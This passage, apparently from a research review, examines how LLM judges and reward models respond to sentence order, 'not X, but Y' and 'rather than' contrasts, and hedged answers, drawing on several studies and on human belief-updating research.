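Hämäläinen suggests that the recency effect comes from training models to predict the next token, which may make nearby words more influential. When all six adjectives are equally relevant, the ones closest to the answer could therefore affect the rating most. This fits the rating prompt, which ends with the list, so the last adjective is the last thing the model reads before it answers.

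But the same explanation fails for the forced choice. That prompt ends with candidate B's adjectives. If they end in praise, B is the criticism-first candidate, and the words nearest the answer favour B. If they end in criticism, A is the criticism-first candidate, and the nearest words favour A by counting against B. Closeness to the answer therefore predicts a preference for criticism first in both formats, but GPT-4o preferred praise first in the forced choice.

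One possible reason for the preference for praise first is that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" may give more weight to the words next to each label. The word right after "Candidate A:" is the first adjective on A's list. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by printing each label after its list. If the guess is right, the preference should weaken or reverse.

The five-point scale may also explain part of the disagreement. GPT-4o gave equal ratings to 135 of the 200 pairs, and those ties could hide slight preferences that the forced choice revealed. The totals are consistent with GPT-4o choosing the higher-rated candidate in all 65 untied pairs and mostly the praise-first one in the tied pairs, which would mean it never reversed a preference. I doubt this explains all of the disagreement, because it would be odd for a model to show recency where its preferences were strong and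 primacy where they were weak, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.

Under either explanation, people who use a model as a judge face the same practical problem. The rating task resembles pointwise grading and the forced choice resembles pairwise grading, so a developer who switched GPT-4o from one to the other could have reversed the advantage of putting praise first.

These results come from bare lists of adjectives, one prompt for each format, and models released in 2024. Some of the labels are also questionable. Asch's list treats "shrewd", "restrained" and "hard-headed" as the unfavourable words in their pairs, and some employers would disagree. Such mislabelling would probably weaken an order effect, because it makes the two halves of the list more alike.

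Some of these order effects may not be mistakes. A person describing a job candidate may mention the most important quality first, in which case it is sensible to give the earlier items slightly more weight (primacy). Giving the later items more weight (recency) is harder to justify, since few people save the most important quality for the end of an unconnected list.

### Newer models and longer texts

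The closest later test, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), varied the position of one piece of scientific evidence. Models were given ten short summaries of biological data and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. A typical hypothesis was that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. One summary strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. The supporting summary appeared first, fourth, seventh or tenth, while the others kept the same order.

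A grader that ignores order would give the same probability in all four places. Igoe and colleagues subtracted the average result for the three later places from the result for first place, so a positive number means primacy. They measured the difference in decibans, a logarithmic unit for odds. An increase of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, raising a probability of 50% to about 56%.

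| Model | Writes out its reasoning | Advantage of first place (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | no | +1.01 |
| Qwen3 | no | +0.69 |
| Qwen3 | yes | +0.20 |
| Ibis0 | no | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | yes | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | −0.27 |
| Ibis0 | yes | −0.27 |

Qwen3 is an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the Ibis0 models are versions of it that Igoe and colleagues trained on this task. Each result is an average over 768 cases. Only GPT-5.6-sol's result is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

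The classifier is the most relevant model for reward modelling because it has the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model. It had the largest primacy effect, although its probabilities were the most accurate overall. A grader can therefore be accurate on average and still respond to order. But ordinary reward models may behave differently, since this is only one classifier and it was trained on hypotheses labelled true or false, not on pairs of responses.

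Writing out the reasoning first reduced primacy by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. In Ibis0, this turned slight primacy into slight recency. The estimate for Qwen3 is much less certain, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

These effects are all fairly small. Even the classifier's would move a probability of 50% by only about six percentage points. The test also used a single strong item among neutral ones, so it doesn't show what happens when praise and criticism appear together.

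A second test by Igoe and colleagues paired a favourable result with an unfavourable one of equal size. They averaged over both orders to remove any order effect, then compared the change in belief from the pair with the sum of the changes from each result alone. The difference was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol and 4.16 for the classifier, or a factor of about 2.6 in the odds. If a grader behaved like the classifier, its scores for the praise alone and the criticism alone would not be enough to predict its score for the two together.

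Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, prompts containing two short documents in direct conflict. Each document recommended a different word, such as "Agile" or "Waterfall", and the prompt asked which word to use. Fitch measured how much more probable the model made one word than the other.

A model may favor a particular word, such as "Waterfall", so each of the 13 word pairs appeared in four versions, covering both document orders and both choices of word for the newer document. Averaging over these versions in the right combination cancels any word preference and leaves the effect of position. In a pilot without this balancing, word preferences produced a swing about six times the size of the position effect in the cleanest condition of the main study.

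The model favoured the first document in all ten conditions, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold with the wording, although the disagreement was the same. Moving a word from the second document to the first multiplied its odds by about 1.4 in the weakest condition and about 5.9 in the strongest. In the strongest condition, the documents had neutral labels and were identical except for the recommended word. Rewording them so that they no longer matched weakened the effect, though Fitch warns that the reworded versions were also more thoroughly balanced, which may account for some of the difference.

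The source of a recommendation mattered more than its position. When one document was presented as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update, the update's recommendation had a clear advantage. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was about four times as large as the position effect. So order seems to matter most when a model has little other information, as with a bare list of adjectives.

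Fitch concludes that no single prompt can show how large a model's order effect is. The same caution applies to Hämäläinen, who used one prompt per format. The study also tested only one model, with one-word answers and vocabulary from project management. Its documents contradict each other, so the model has to side with one, whereas both statements in a mixed evaluation can be true.

Order also affects what models write. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of news articles about abortion, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six orders, with instructions to represent every side fairly. The summaries were closer in meaning, as measured by BERTScore, to whichever article came first. Similarity did not detectably differ between the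 second and third articles.

Position accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in BERTScore and had no significant effect on two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual consistency. A small effect could still matter for a judge that writes a critique before it gives a score. If the critique focuses on the opening of a response, the score may also give the opening more weight.

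No published study seems to have reordered the sentences of real reviews, essays or feedback and had a grader score them again. This is difficult partly because most sentences depend on the ones before them. If a review says "The battery lasts two days. It takes six hours to charge", reversing the sentences makes it unclear what "It" refers to, so a lower score might be justified. A fair test would need sentences that make sense in either order.

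### When people favour the last word

Human judgement also shows both primacy and recency. The best-known account of when each occurs is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn developed around 1990. In this model, a person starts with an opinion and adjusts it as each new item arrives. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the model's main assumption, a contrast effect. The higher the current opinion, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it.

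In a simple version, the opinion $S$ lies between 0 and 1. Praise of strength $p$ and criticism of strength $n$, also between 0 and 1, change it as follows:

$$\text{praise: } S \to S + p(1 - S) \qquad \text{criticism: } S \to S - nS$$

Suppose that a reader starts at 0.5 and that both strengths are 0.4. With the praise first, the opinion rises to 0.7 and then falls by 0.28 to 0.42. With the criticism first, it falls to 0.3 and then rises by 0.28 to 0.58. The second item moves the opinion further than the first in both cases because the first has left more room for it. The two final opinions differ by

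$$\big[S(1-n) + p\big(1 - S(1-n)\big)\big] - \big[S + p(1-S)\big](1-n) = pn$$

which is 0.16 here. The starting opinion cancels out. The gap grows with the strength of either item, so strong praise next to strong criticism should produce the most recency.

Two pieces of praise produce the same final opinion in either order, because each one closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) likewise notes that the full model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions on people, who showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training meant to help them understand the task did not remove the effect.

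This applies to people who revise their opinion after every item. When they judge only at the end of a short, simple series, the belief-adjustment model predicts primacy, because they start from the early items and adjust too little for the rest. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average at the end. They gave the earlier numbers more weight, much as people had done with personality traits in earlier studies. For long or complicated material, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency even in a final judgement, since people would save effort by updating as they went along.

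That last prediction failed in a 2025 experiment on legal judgement. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Those who judged after every piece put the final probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged only after each full set showed no significant difference. A further group of 93 people, who judged the first set piece by piece and the second all at once, also showed no significant difference.

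Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite earlier work which found that people who form a judgement as information arrives tend towards primacy, while people who judge from memory tend towards recency. This is hard to reconcile with Hogarth and Einhorn, who expect recency from people who judge as they go. The difference may be that stating an opinion after every item makes people revise it each time, which forming a silent impression doesn't require.

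Language models do not fit either account well. The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy for a single judgement at the end of a short, simple list. Rating six adjectives is such a task, but all three of Hämäläinen's models leaned towards recency. The results on written reasoning fit the belief-adjustment model better. Writing about the evidence item by item resembles judging step by step, and it shifted both Qwen3 and Ibis0 towards later evidence. This is only an analogy, because Igoe and colleagues did not test whether their models' reasoning worked that way.

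Human order effects could also reach reward models through their training data. An annotator who reads two complete responses before picking one is judging at the end, so the studies above suggest either primacy or no order effect. If annotators favour responses that open with praise, a reward model could learn the same preference from their choices. Its scores would then match those choices but still depend on sentence order.

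## Reward for "not X, but Y" and "X rather than Y"

Some contrasts reject a statement instead of conceding it, as in "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk". The true cause can also come first, as in "The bottleneck is the disk, not the CPU" or "the disk rather than the CPU". Many readers now see such sentences as a sign of chatbot writing. In October 2026, two research groups published tests of whether graders reward them.

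*Not X, but When* covers the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied "rather than" in English papers on natural language processing. The writer rejects X in "not X, but Y" and Y in "X rather than Y".

### Contrasts that the context calls for

Rejecting an alternative is useful when somebody might believe it. *Not X, but When* turns this idea into a decision tree for classifying individual uses. The tree first marks a use as defective if the sentence gets the facts wrong, attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or rejects the alternative in a way that makes the reader lose track of the point.

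A use without defects faces three more questions:

- Are the two parts really a rejection and its replacement?
- Does the context give a reason to reject this alternative, apart from the contrast itself?
- Does the rejection add anything that the text has not already settled?

A use is substantive if the answer to all three questions is yes, and optional, meaning correct but unneeded, if any answer is no. If a user reports that a faster CPU did not help, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk" is substantive. The contrast is unlicensed if no one has brought up the CPU, and redundant if the answer has already ruled the CPU out. Both count as optional.

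Five commercial models used the construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in 5,285 answers to Chinese prompts. The rate in a collection of human writing was 0.94, though the people were answering different prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied the tree to 307 of the models' uses and labelled 141 substantive, 162 optional and four defective. The researchers audited its labels. Of 33 human uses, 21 were substantive and 11 optional.

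The line between substantive and optional contrasts is blurry: two annotators with a background in linguistics agreed on the main category in only 77 of 100 cases. Even so, a good grader should on average give more credit to substantive contrasts, since optional ones mostly take up the reader's time.

### Reordering and deleting the contrast

The researchers compared each answer with three edited versions. An English equivalent would be:

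- **Original:** "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk."
- **Reordered:** "The bottleneck is the disk, not the CPU."
- **Split:** "The bottleneck is the disk. It is not the CPU."
- **Affirmed claim only:** "The bottleneck is the disk."

The reordered version tests whether the order affects graders' scores, and the last version tests whether including the rejection raises them at all. The study reports no results for the split version.

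Five reward models scored the full answers. On optional uses, three of them (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) preferred the original to the reordered version in 68% to 77% of pairs, excluding ties. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original, and InternLM2 preferred the reordered version.

Since an edit can damage an answer in other ways, another model, HY3, rated the versions on up to 24 aspects of general quality. The researchers kept only the pairs with identical ratings on every aspect that applied. These pairs include both substantive and optional uses.

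| Reward model | Original against reordered (wins–losses–ties) | Original's share of untied pairs | Original against affirmed claim only (wins–losses–ties) | Original's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36–10–11 | 78% | 39–18–2 | 68% |
| Skywork | 30–11–26 | 73% | 36–16–19 | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 38–14–5 | 73% | 29–26–4 | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 24–20–13 | 55% | 38–17–4 | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 16–28–23 | 36% | 28–24–19 | 54% |

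The percentages leave out ties, which makes some preferences look more consistent than they are. Skywork gave equal scores to 26 of the 67 reordered pairs and scored the original higher in only 45% of the 67. InternLM2's reversal is also uncertain here, because a split at least as uneven as 16 to 28 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

A reward model that favors the original order doesn't always favor mentioning the rejected alternative. OffsetBias gave clearly higher scores to answers in the original order, but mentioning the rejected alternative hardly changed its scores. ArmoRM scored answers clearly higher when they mentioned the rejected alternative, but the order made little difference.

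### Judges and unneeded contrasts

Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, each compared the same versions in pairs, with every pair presented in both orders. The researchers converted the verdicts to a scale where 0.5 is a tie, 0.75 is a slight preference for the original, and 1 is a strong preference for it.

For unlicensed contrasts, Claude averaged 0.63 against a version that kept only the affirmed claim and 0.56 against a reordered version. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.52 in both comparisons. Both judges slightly preferred the longer answer with the unneeded rejection, even though their instructions listed concision as a criterion.

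Neither judge's preference detectably depended on whether the contrast was needed. Claude's averages for substantive uses were 0.63 and 0.57, almost the same as for unlicensed ones. A difference of a few hundredths could have gone undetected with these sample sizes, and imprecise labels would also make a real difference look smaller.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also sorted the uses. When the decision tree directed it to the context, it could distinguish many needed contrasts from unneeded ones, but its verdicts as a judge did not reflect this distinction. Adding the tree's questions to the judge's prompt might therefore help, although the study did not try this.

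One of the answers, a commentary on Messi's World Cup title, said he was champion not "because he finally won" but because of two decades of effort. Nobody had claimed that winning was all there was to the title, so the contrast was unwarranted. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it to the reordered version because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

The reward models did only slightly better. Taken together, they rewarded keeping the rejected alternative more when the contrast was substantive, but only by about 1.5% of a standard deviation in their scores. There was no detectable difference for reordering.

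### Order or naturalness

The three reward models that preferred "not X, but Y" may have been responding to side effects of the reordering rather than to the order itself. Reordering a Mandarin "not X, but Y" sentence removes *ershi*, the word that marks the correction, and leaves the rejected alternative at the end. It can also make the sentence less idiomatic. When the judge preferred the original version of a swimmer's victory speech, one reason it gave was that the original was "more natural".

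Quality matching doesn't rule this out. The researchers deliberately didn't match on the clarity of the construction, so a reordered sentence could be clumsier than the original and still count as equal in quality. Preferring the more idiomatic sentence is a bias only if the task is to judge something other than the writing, such as whether the diagnosis of the bottleneck is right.

Naturalness ratings from native speakers would help separate the two explanations. If the preference for the original order persisted in pairs they rated equally natural, naturalness would be a less likely cause. The split version could also help, since it uses two ordinary sentences and puts the affirmed claim first.

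### Deleting "rather than"

Zamaraeva and colleagues first measured how often papers use "rather than". The rate rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, while "instead of", which means much the same thing, became less common. When GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, wrote papers from real titles and abstracts, it used "rather than" about twice per 1,000 words.

To test whether reward models favour "rather than", the researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and made two altered versions of each. One of their examples of a legitimate use is "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations". The first version deletes everything from "rather than" onwards, and the second replaces it with a clause of about the same length that contains no contrast, such as "described in its section on training".

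The second alteration matters because deletion also makes a sentence shorter and less informative. If a reward model only rewards length, it should score the replacement as high as the original.

Four Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models scored each version as a chatbot's reply to a user who gave the preceding sentence and asked for the next one. The table gives the average score differences.

| Language model underneath | Original minus deleted | Replacement minus deleted | Original minus replacement |
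|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The replacement clause added 54% to 70% as much reward as the original clause, so most of the apparent reward for "rather than" came from having more text there. But the original still scored higher than the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases. Its average advantage ranged from 0.26 to 1.13, which corresponds to a 56% to 76% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula.

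The Mandarin test had no such length control. One of its reward models was the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, so part of that model's preference for keeping the rejected alternative was probably a preference for longer answers.

Tone does not explain the remaining advantage. GPT-6-sol rated the sentiment of each version from −2 to +2, and the averages were +0.02 for the originals, +0.13 for the replacements and +0.07 for the shortened sentences. A reward model that favoured positive language would have slightly preferred the replacements. The advantage also remained when the researchers controlled for the difference in sentiment.

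The clause's content is harder to rule out. A paper's author wrote the original clause for a reason, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 invented the replacement to fill the space. A reward model might prefer the original because it is more relevant, whether or not it contains a contrast. Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge that one replacement per sentence can't separate form from content. In the 90 sentences from 2019, the original's advantage over the replacement was clear for only two of the four models.

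Two of the researchers had also marked which uses annoyed them, without knowing which paper each use came from. For three of the four reward models, the clause raised the score more in uses that annoyed the first researcher than in those that researcher found legitimate, even at equal length. The pattern did not appear for the second researcher. This comparison is tentative because it included only 40 annoying uses for the first researcher and 26 for the second.

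### What raters choose

The same researchers also used four public preference datasets to estimate how a phrase changes the odds that a rater chooses a response, after adjusting for length. An odds ratio of 1 means the phrase makes no difference. A ratio of 1.37 means that a response with the phrase would win about 58% of comparisons against an otherwise equal response without it.

| Form | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 as rater) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) |
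|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the disk rather than the CPU" | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| "not only the CPU but the disk" | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| "the disk, not the CPU" | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| "not the CPU but the disk" | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| "the disk instead of the CPU" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the model judges did. If reward models give the phrase higher scores, they may have learned to do so from human choices. These are correlations, though, and responses that contain "rather than" may also be more precise or better argued.

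In the table, the form with the affirmed claim first ("the disk, not the CPU") has a higher odds ratio than the form with the rejection first ("not the CPU but the disk") in all four datasets. Three of the reward models preferred the opposite order in Mandarin. The English comparison is much looser, because it involves different responses and an automatic search that picks up some false matches. Still, it suggests that the Mandarin preference has more to do with Mandarin idiom than with a general preference for putting the rejection first.

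### Contrast as a display of honesty

Zamaraeva and colleagues point to what they call disavowals, in which writers decline a stronger claim about their own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Like a hedge, a disavowal tells the reader how far to trust the claim, so a rater who values honesty could reasonably reward it.

UltraFeedback allows a partial test. It contains 256,000 responses from 2023 language models, each given a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Because the instruction was random, consistent differences in wording should be due to it. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%. It lowered the odds of "not only X but Y", which amplifies a claim, by 32%.

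Telling models to state their level of confidence did not make any of these forms more common. Models asked in general terms to be honest seem to have used contrast to sound careful, while those asked for a confidence level could show care by stating one. But the experiment changed only what models wrote, so it doesn't show that graders mistake contrast for honesty.

### Which training stage adds the construction

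The two research groups reached different conclusions about when models acquire the habit. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it next on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. For this last step, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Some developers add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

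*Not X, but When* compares 12 saved versions of open models from five families. The Mandarin construction was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model in all five families. It rose again after DPO in both families with a DPO version, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three stages of Tülu 3 write English papers and found no overall rise in "rather than":

| Source of the title and abstract | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
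|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2026 papers | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

*(Uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in first drafts.)*

The results conflict less than they seem to. The English test did not include the base model, so the only step both groups measured is DPO in Tülu 3. Tülu 3's first drafts contained 23 uses of "rather than" after supervised fine-tuning, 21 after DPO and 26 in the final version. The Mandarin increase after DPO was about 1.5 uses per 100,000 characters. Numbers this small can change easily. For example, leaving out answers that were cut off reverses OLMo 2's rise between the base model and supervised fine-tuning.

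The phrases, languages and tasks also differ. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, found that the use of "not X, but Y" and similar forms depended heavily on the type of text. Claude models used them about twice as often as human speakers in speeches, but only a fifth as often as people in informal answers to questions. The paper tested seven types of text, so neither result is firm. If the pattern is real, a training stage could make the construction more common in chat answers without making it more common in academic papers.

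Tülu 3's preference data gives little reason to expect a rise in either language. The odds ratio for "rather than" is only 1.09. The Mandarin construction appears in 86 chosen responses and 75 rejected ones, out of about 272,000 pairs. After adjustment for length and the share of Chinese text, its odds ratio is 0.95 (interval 0.67 to 1.33). OLMo 2's data shows a larger raw difference, with 253 chosen responses against 200 rejected ones, but the adjusted odds ratio is also close to 1. A direct preference for the construction therefore doesn't explain the Mandarin rise after DPO. The rise might be a side effect of a more emphatic style, or chance.

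Both groups found that heavy use is concentrated in commercial models. Ten of the 12 open versions used the Mandarin construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, about half the human rate. Tülu 3 used "rather than" no more often than the original papers did, while three recent Claude models used it in nearly every paper. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce heavy use. The habit may depend on commercial developers' preference data and training goals, which outsiders can't examine.

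The habit may have another cause. Cybernetic Forests' newsletter essay *It's Not Just X. It's Y* suggests, without offering data, that it comes from training on checkable problems, where a model reaches the answer by rejecting wrong ones ("It wasn't Thursday, it was Wednesday"). Tülu 3's final training stage used this kind of training without increasing "rather than", which is slight evidence against the idea, but Tülu 3 is a small model and longer training might have a different effect.

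Newer models may also have learned to use these contrasts from web text. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* reports that their rate on English web pages rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 2.36 at the start of 2026. Models trained on recent pages would therefore be exposed to the construction more often, even before preference training.

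### One contrast and many

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of judging responses in pairs. When a rater compares two answers to one prompt, a single disavowal can make an answer look careful, and the rater's choice then rewards it. The problem appears later, when a reader meets the same move throughout a paper and again in the next. No single comparison includes all that reading, so the training data can't reflect the problem.

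Their figures for annoyance show how a small cost builds up. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The first reader found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 annoying. At that rate, a paper with eight uses, the 2026 average, has about a 62% chance of containing at least one that annoys this reader, compared with 11.5% for a paper with one use. Because the number of uses varies between papers, the estimated chance across all 2026 papers is 51%, or 42% based on the second reader's judgments. The two readers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, so a rater who saw only one or two uses might well find nothing wrong.

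This account explains why raters would miss repetition across many answers, but they can still notice it within one. OLMo 2's preference data suggests they may. Among responses with the Mandarin construction, the chosen ones used it 1.21 times on average and the rejected ones 1.36 times. The difference is small and could have other causes, and Tülu 3's data shows nothing similar once one response with 41 uses is excluded.

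Neither group varied the number of contrasts in a response and had graders score the results. A direct test would score versions of one answer with none, one, three and six unneeded contrasts, keeping content and length as constant as possible. If each added contrast raised a reward model's score as much as the first, training on those scores would encourage a policy to keep adding them. If later contrasts raised the score less, or lowered it, pairwise training could limit the habit within a response, but still not across the many responses someone reads in a week.

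## Hedged answers before model judges

Developers who want honest chatbots train them to hedge when unsure. A model judge then has to set how much credit "I think it's 53" gets when the correct answer is 53.

Two benchmarks have compared how model judges treat plain answers and hedged versions of them, and their results seem to conflict. In the earlier one, some judges rejected many correct answers once they contained a hedge. In the later one, a judge accepted almost every hedged correct answer when judging answers one at a time, but nearly always chose the plain version when comparing the two.

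### Adding hedges to finished answers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built the earlier benchmark, EMBER, in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* It was apparently the first systematic test of how judges respond to hedges and strengtheners. The researchers took the 20 most common hedges and the 20 most common strengtheners from the counts of chatbot output in *Relying on the Unreliable* and sampled them in proportion to their frequency. GPT-4o inserted one into each finished answer, with instructions not to change the answer's meaning. People then checked the results and corrected 2% to 4% of them.

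The question-answering part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People had labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and replied only "Yes" or "No" to whether that version was correct. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each judge accepted.

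| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

All five judges accepted fewer hedged answers than plain ones. Strengtheners led to drops of at most five points, and only GPT-3.5-turbo penalised them about as much as hedges. Hedging led to a 19-point drop for GPT-4o, far more than for Llama-3-70B or even GPT-3.5-turbo, which conflicts with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more robust. On the Bing chatbot's correct answers, GPT-4o's drop was only 6.6 points.

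In Lee and colleagues' separate results for the two sets of questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted fewer correct answers in both sets when they were hedged. Lee and colleagues describe this judge as an exception that favours marked answers, but their main results for it seem to have the correct and incorrect answers swapped. The figures in the table above combine the separate results.

Hedges also made judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. It was stricter with every hedged answer, right or wrong, and was no better at spotting errors.

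### Hedges in pairwise grading

EMBER's pairwise part uses 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. One hedged answer correctly gives 53 as the first prime number above 50 but opens with "I'm not sure". Each judge had to choose the correct answer without a reference answer and could not declare a tie. Lee and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly.

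| Judge | Both plain | Only the wrong answer hedged | Only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 94.1% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 95.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 90.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 96.2% | 88.3% |

When only the correct answer was hedged, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was slightly below chance. When both answers were hedged, accuracy barely changed for any judge. But Llama-3-8B changed its verdict on 22% of those pairs, compared with 2.4% for GPT-4o, and about as many of its verdicts became correct as became incorrect. Hedges therefore seem to make a weak judge less stable as well as stricter.

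Lee and colleagues then used Llama-3-70B to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, on questions where both, one or neither might be right. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answer in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, that figure fell to 22.8%, making GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, appear much better than GPT-4o.

This fall is partly due to how close the contest was. The hedges divided GPT-4o's odds of winning by about 4.8. In the test with exactly one correct answer, a hedge on that answer divided the same judge's odds of choosing it by about 3. A similar change in odds shifts the chance of winning much more in a near-even contest than in a lopsided one. A chatbot that hedged every answer, even the easy ones, would also deserve to lose some credit.

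People did not penalise hedges in the same way, at least when they graded answers one at a time. Nine people, in three groups that each saw only one version, judged 100 of the question-answering items against the reference answers. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges, a difference of about one judgement in 300. The sample is too small to rule out a penalty of a few points. Nobody was asked to choose between a plain and a hedged answer, and people may favour the plain one in that setting too.

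### A penalty that disappeared

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) expected to find EMBER's penalty in other languages. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer appears in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), once plainly and once with a mild hedge such as "I think" or "probably", for a total of 5,120 items. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and it always had a reference answer.

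In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 19 of 20 plain correct answers (95%) and 12 of 20 hedged ones (60%). This seemed to confirm the penalty, but when Datta and Baitalik read through the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. They replaced the templates with simpler ones and added automatic checks for problems such as duplicates and wrong answers that accidentally contained the right one.

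In the full benchmark, the judge accepted 1,278 of 1,280 plain correct answers (99.84%) and 1,279 of 1,280 hedged ones (99.92%). Only ten of its 5,120 pointwise verdicts were wrong, and none of the errors seems related to hedging. Seven came from a question where "Moon" was labeled right and "Luna" was labeled wrong.

The new templates probably explain most of the change, but the number of questions also grew from five to 320, and Datta and Baitalik do not report how the old templates perform on the larger set. At the very least, the pilot shows how easily a clumsy hedge can make a judge look biased. EMBER may have some of the same problem. One of its strengthened answers states that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, which a judge could reasonably mark down for its English.

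In the pairwise part, the judge chose the more correct of two answers or declared a tie, with the order randomised.

| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct against plain incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When a plain answer and a hedged answer were both correct, the judge chose the plain one 99.7% of the time. When only the hedged answer was correct, the plain answer's confident tone almost never misled the judge. Datta and Baitalik conclude that assertiveness acts as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers.

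### What reconciles the two benchmarks

A small penalty for hedging can leave verdicts unchanged when a judge grades answers singly but decide the winner when it compares two correct answers. Suppose a judge internally scores a correct answer 10 and a wrong one 0, subtracts 1 for a hedge, and accepts anything above 5. Graded singly, the plain and hedged correct answers score 10 and 9, so both pass. Side by side, the plain one wins every time, though a hedged correct answer still beats a plain wrong one by 9 to 0. These made-up numbers reproduce most of PolyJudge-Uncertain's results.

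They fail on pairs where both answers are wrong. A penalty of 1 should make the plain answer win those too, but the judge called 89% of them ties. Perhaps every wrong answer scores zero, with or without a hedge. If so, the hedge acts more like a deduction from the credit for a correct answer than like a general fault of style.

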